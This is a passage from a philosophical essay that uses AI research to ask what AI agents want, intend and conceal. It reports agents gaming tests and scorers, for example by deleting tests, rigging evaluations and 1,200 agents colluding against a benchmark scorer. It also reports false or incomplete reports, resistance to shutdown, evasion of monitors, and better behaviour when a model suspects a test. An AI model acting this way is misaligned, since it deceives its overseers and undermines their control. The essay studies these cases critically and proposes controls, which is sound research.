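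One experiment bears on this question but doesn't settle it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user said they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads, or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the original pretrained model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words that were supposed to be the user's. Perhaps the network had acquired the preferences itself, or perhaps it was still writing as the Assistant without having been asked to.

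The explanation of why the test was deleted depends on which agent we say deleted it. In "It deleted the test because it wanted the suite to pass", both uses of "it" seem to refer to the same thing. On the persona selection model, the Assistant wanted the suite to pass, but the whole system, including the network and the program that runs its commands, deleted the file. The network's representation of the Assistant as wanting this caused the deletion. Davidson required the agent's own want to be the cause, and a representation of someone else's want doesn't obviously meet that requirement. When a novelist makes David write a lukewarm reference, for example, his ambition explains his action in the story but isn't her reason for typing.

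An interpretationist has a good answer to the comparison with a novelist. The novelist has a life outside the book, and her own wants predict most of what she does. If the Assistant's wants predict the system's conduct better than anything else about it does, they are the system's wants, and calling them a performance adds nothing. The system would only be playing a part if some other set of aims predicted its conduct better, for example because it dropped the Assistant's scruples whenever doing so served those aims. Chalmers's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires would belong to the system on the same grounds.

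Calling a false sentence a lie takes still more care, because the sentence can have several sources. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed the number herself, or may be using it to send readers a coded message. Similarly, suppose a test has failed and an agent reports that all tests pass. If the network kept track of the failure and wrote an Assistant that conceals it, the Assistant lied. If the network lost track of the failure in a long log, the Assistant made an honest mistake. If the false report served some purpose of the network's own, the network deceived the developer, using the Assistant only as a means.

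The next morning, she also has to decide what to do about the agent. If the liar existed only in that conversation, closing the window got rid of it, although the next conversation may well produce another like it. If the liar was the Assistant, she will meet the same character in every new conversation until someone changes the training, and she has reason to distrust its reports on her other projects too.

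## What happens when conduct, self-report and internal evidence are compared?

If the developer asks her agent why it deleted the test, it will nearly always give an answer, and the answer will usually make sense. But researchers have started to compare what models say about themselves with what they do and what happens inside them, and the results give her reasons to be careful about trusting that answer.

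### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated that the answer was somewhere in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to the estimate is 95, which is what the model wrote. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

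As a report of what happened, that reply seems to be false, since the researchers found nothing like carrying. But "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, which is what a teacher usually wants. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 may explain that ten twelves are 120 and two more make 24. She has justified her answer, and nobody would accuse her of lying about how she got it. The model's reply is a good justification too. But she would admit, if pressed, that she just knew the answer, whereas Claude's reply described steps it had supposedly taken, so it is natural to read it as a report. The false report probably wasn't a lie, because nothing suggests that the model kept track of its real method and described another one instead.

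ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, but nobody taught it how to add, and it developed the parallel routes during training. The newsletter's conclusion that the model has no access to its own methods goes further than the evidence, which shows only that this explanation didn't reflect the method used. When a language model writes an explanation, its computations can draw on activations from earlier in the text, so traces of the original addition may still be available.

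Both methods give 95, so correct answers don't show which one the model used, but mistakes might. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85. A model that gets the last digit right and the estimate wrong could as easily write 105, and many errors like that would be evidence against carrying. If the model had written out the carrying before giving its answer, "I carried the one" might well have been true, because those steps would have been part of the token history from which it produced the answer.

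Anscombe's question "Why?" still applies fairly well in this case. If we ask the model why it wrote 95, "because that's the sum" gives a reason, and nothing in the circuit tracing contradicts it. The two routes are like the substances in the nerve fibres of the man at the pump. Those substances are part of what happens when he acts, but he doesn't produce them on purpose and nobody expects him to know about them.

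However, the man would say that he didn't know about them, and for Anscombe that answer shows that he isn't producing them on purpose. But when Claude was asked about a process it apparently knew nothing about, it described a different one. If an agent has a plausible answer to every "Why?", its answers can't show which things it did on purpose.

The developer can check whether her agent is like this by inserting into its token history a command it never issued, perhaps one deleting a harmless file, and asking why it issued that command. If it gives a reason as readily as it does for its own commands, she should treat its other reasons as justifications at best. These may still be useful. If the agent's stated reason for deleting the test is that the test was out of date, she can check whether it was, but she can't conclude that this was why the agent deleted it.

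### Owning up

A wrong account of addition does little harm, but developers would like to rely on a model's account of its own cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how models described their conduct in the institute's tests. In these tests, a model must use hacking skills to find a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment, while staying within set limits. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes beyond the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

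Every model in the analysis sometimes attempted to cheat. Another language model searched the records for cheating, and because it may have missed some, AISI treats the rates as minimums. When researchers asked the models about what they had done, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed.

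AISI thinks some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. Others may have been making excuses, which would be worded much like honest explanations. The reasoning that models wrote while working was not a reliable guide either, since it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, though, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it. These cases are more informative because they show that the model had not overlooked that possibility.

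*When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a student project, found agents that more readily admitted to cheating. The students gave four models a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios, varying the threats, the difficulty and the instructions against cheating. When the task was impossible, agents often rigged the evaluation, sometimes even when the prompt prohibited it. They often wrote that they were choosing a dishonest approach to avoid failure.

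After the arithmetic case, we can't take even a confession at face value, because it too is what a person in that situation might write. But much of it is easy to check, since the students knew that the task was impossible, what the prompt prohibited and what the agent had done. Only the stated motive, "to avoid failure", needs more evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to change what happens to an agent that fails.

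### A mistaken map

Conduct can mislead us about an agent's goals if we don't know its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to discover both. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move one square at a time through a grid towards a goal, and gave it the whole grid as text. We could describe a bad move in at least two ways. The model may not really be trying to reach the goal, or it may be trying but have misjudged where something is.

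The researchers first looked at behaviour alone. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as always going east. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The behavioural tests alone therefore showed that "It wants to reach the goal" was a good but incomplete description.

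They then trained a probe to reconstruct how the model represented the grid. From the activations just before the model began its written reasoning and the coordinates of a square, the probe predicted what the square contained. It was correct about 70–75% of the time. Its maps were blurred, often showing the goal in several neighbouring squares, but its best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps off.

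Next, the researchers worked out the best moves on each of these maps and compared them with what the model had done:

| Moves considered | Standard of comparison | Share that were optimal |
|---|---|---|
| All moves | The real grid | About 87% |
| All moves | The decoded map | 82.5% |
| Moves that were mistakes in the real grid | The decoded map | 57.9% |

The last row is the best evidence that the model was trying to reach the goal but had misjudged the position, because 57.9% of its mistakes would have been sensible if the decoded map had been accurate. But in a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would match a slightly inaccurate map by luck. We would need to know how many to judge how strong this evidence is.

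The first two rows are harder to explain because the decoded map predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. If the map showed what the model believed, it should have predicted them at least as well. Arghal and colleagues think it did worse because they had reduced each blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. Their explanation may be right, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

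To test whether the model was using the map, Arghal and colleagues also replaced its activations with those from a version of the grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This altered the model's choices only when done in every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where the probe had read the map had no effect. They conclude that they haven't established a causal link between the map and the moves. Until someone does, a representationalist shouldn't call the map the model's belief, although it may be a copy of information that the model uses elsewhere.

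They also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the best decoder got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is a weak baseline because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. After the model wrote its reasoning, the next move was easier to decode from the activations and the map was harder to decode. Perhaps the model had finished computing where things were and had selected its next action.

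### Finishing the task or staying switched on?

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down while they were working on a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as misjudging its priorities while trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, though many people would describe such behaviour as self-preservation. The company's interpretability team read the reasoning that the model wrote in one of Palisade's experiments. They then made clear in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, and the model stopped resisting.

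Clearer instructions worked less well on other models. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's own account, reports that they reduced the behaviour, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disobeyed. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The rate of resistance varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain if the models were only confused about priorities, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight.

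The rival descriptions make different predictions:

| Description | If the task is already finished | If the task is unfinished but shutdown clearly comes first |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to keep running for its own sake | Resists | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying |
| It wants to finish the task | Complies | May resist |
| It misunderstood its priorities | Complies | Complies |

Gemini's behaviour fits the last row, and the behaviour of the OpenAI models fits the middle one better. The same description need not be right for every model. The right-hand column is also less decisive than it looks, because a clearer instruction makes the developer's wishes clearer but may also give the model a stronger reason to comply. If the resistance stops, the model may have misunderstood the original instruction, or understood and ignored it. A test that varies whether there is any work left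 to do avoids this problem.

Palisade's paper attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the two sides disagreed less than the word "self-preservation" suggests. A model that resists only to finish its work keeps itself running on purpose, but as a means, just as the man at the pump moves his arm on purpose without caring about arm movements for their own sake. So "it was preserving itself" can be true even if the model has no wish to survive. This distinction is only partly reassuring, because an agent at work usually has something left to finish.

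Most of the progress in this dispute came from changing the instructions and watching what the models did. Even an interpretability team at Google DeepMind based its explanation on the model's written reasoning and responses to new prompts, not on its activations.

### Washoe and the swan

Summerfield and colleagues had warned about research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare work on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed.

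Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague hypotheses, and mental language that the results don't justify. Palisade's later experiments answer the first two complaints fairly well, because they ran very many trials and varied the instructions. Without that variation, we would have little reason to prefer one description of the shutdown behaviour to another.

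The complaint about mental language is harder to assess. Google DeepMind explains Gemini's behaviour as a misguided attempt to complete what it perceived as its primary goal. This sounds more cautious and less alarming than "self-preservation", but "attempt", "perceived" and "goal" are intentional terms too. If researchers gave up such words altogether, they couldn't state their disagreement.

In other cases the warning is justified. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to cover their tracks. He said that models are aware of being monitored and that evading the monitors is the most efficient way to get their reward. But models could learn to evade monitors without being aware of them. If outputs that a monitor catches earn no reward, training will favour outputs that it doesn't catch, just as predators can make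 moths better camouflaged without any moth knowing about birds. Mazeika may be right that the models are aware, but that claim needs separate evidence. For example, researchers could describe a new kind of monitor to a model, without further training, and see whether the model changes its behaviour in a way that would evade that particular monitor.

### What counts as a cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. By December 2026, scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

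In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It presumably deleted the file on purpose to free up space, but we can't tell from this whether it knew that the other team needed it. If it did, "cheated" is a natural description, but if it never checked, it was careless. A company choosing an agent may not mind that one score covers both, since the other team loses its file either way. But TechRadar's quotation from Gray Swan about "dishonest actions" applies only to an agent that knew what it was doing or meant to hide it.

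Different ways of counting also make the same agent look better or worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, and 11% on CheatBench. These results don't contradict each other. Phan and colleagues average ten categories of task, and in software engineering they count a task if the agent cheats in at least one recorded attempt. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of attempts, independently, and makes five attempts at each task. It will cheat at least once on 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the tasks, so a rate of 5% per attempt and a rate of 23% per task would describe the same conduct.

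*Every Model Cheats* (2026), which studies hacking tests like AISI's, tries to take intention into account without asking the agent. It flags a web search as cheating if the query names the challenge or the competition it came from, whether or not the agent finds a solution. An earlier audit of the same challenges found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%), but it did not cover failed attempts.

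The wording of a search query seems to be much better evidence of an agent's intention than an explanation given afterwards, because the agent wrote the query to find something and its wording determined what the agent could find. An agent might conceivably search for a challenge by name to clarify the rules, but researchers can check this by looking at which results the agent opened and what it did with them.

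Messages between agents can be even more revealing. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark. The scorer has no beliefs, so strictly speaking only the people who read its scores could be deceived. The agents wrote these messages to one another, not to explain themselves to a researcher. If one agent proposes a trick and another carries it out, the proposal has helped to produce the behaviour, whereas we usually don't know whether the reasons a model gives afterwards played any part in what it did.

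### What the report leaves out

An agent can also mislead people by saying too little. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

"Omitted" is the safer description, because it requires only that the agent should have mentioned the missing file and didn't. "Concealed" also implies that the agent left it out to stop the user from finding out. The agent may instead have lost track of the problem during a long task, or learned from training that people prefer short reports.

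The effect of the added instructions doesn't show which explanation is right. An agent that had been trying to be brief would start mentioning obstacles once it knew users wanted to hear about them. But an agent that had been hiding its failures might also stop if directly ordered to. As in the shutdown experiments, the instructions give the agent both information and a reason to obey.

Comparing different kinds of obstacle would reveal more. Suppose that in some runs the missing file makes the agent's work look incomplete, and in others it is just as relevant but reflects badly on nobody. If the agent omits details only for brevity, it should leave out both about equally often. If it reports the harmless obstacles and omits those that make its work look bad, its behaviour looks much more like concealment. A probe could then help rule out forgetting by showing whether the network still represented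 the file as missing when the agent wrote the report.

### When the agent suspects a test

All these results are harder to interpret if an agent suspects it is being tested, because a clean record may then show only that it doesn't cheat when it thinks somebody is checking.

In some runs of the student project on hacking, Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The students compared how often it cheated in those runs with how often it cheated when it described the situation as real. However, they didn't control which runs made Claude suspicious. An obviously impossible task might lead a model both to suspect a test and to cheat, so suspicion and cheating would go together even if neither caused the other. The students could have checked whether suspicion affected cheating by adding signs of a test to randomly chosen runs.

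An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave worse, not better. If it takes an impossible sorting task for a puzzle, it may conclude that it is supposed to find a loophole, even if it would never look for one when handling a customer's data. Its test results would then exaggerate how much it cheats in ordinary work.

If researchers can't make a test realistic enough, they can try to change how the model represents it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent a situation as artificial, and in some tests its behaviour got somewhat worse. This suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising those tests as tests, which its conduct alone had not revealed.

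It doesn't follow that Claude behaved well *in order to* pass. People sit up straighter on camera, usually without intending to mislead anyone. A model might likewise have learned to be more careful in situations that resemble tests. Researchers could investigate this by telling the model in some runs that the results will decide whether it is retrained, and in others that nobody will use them. If the model thinks it is being tested in both cases but behaves better only when the results matter, it becomes much more plausible that it was trying to pass.
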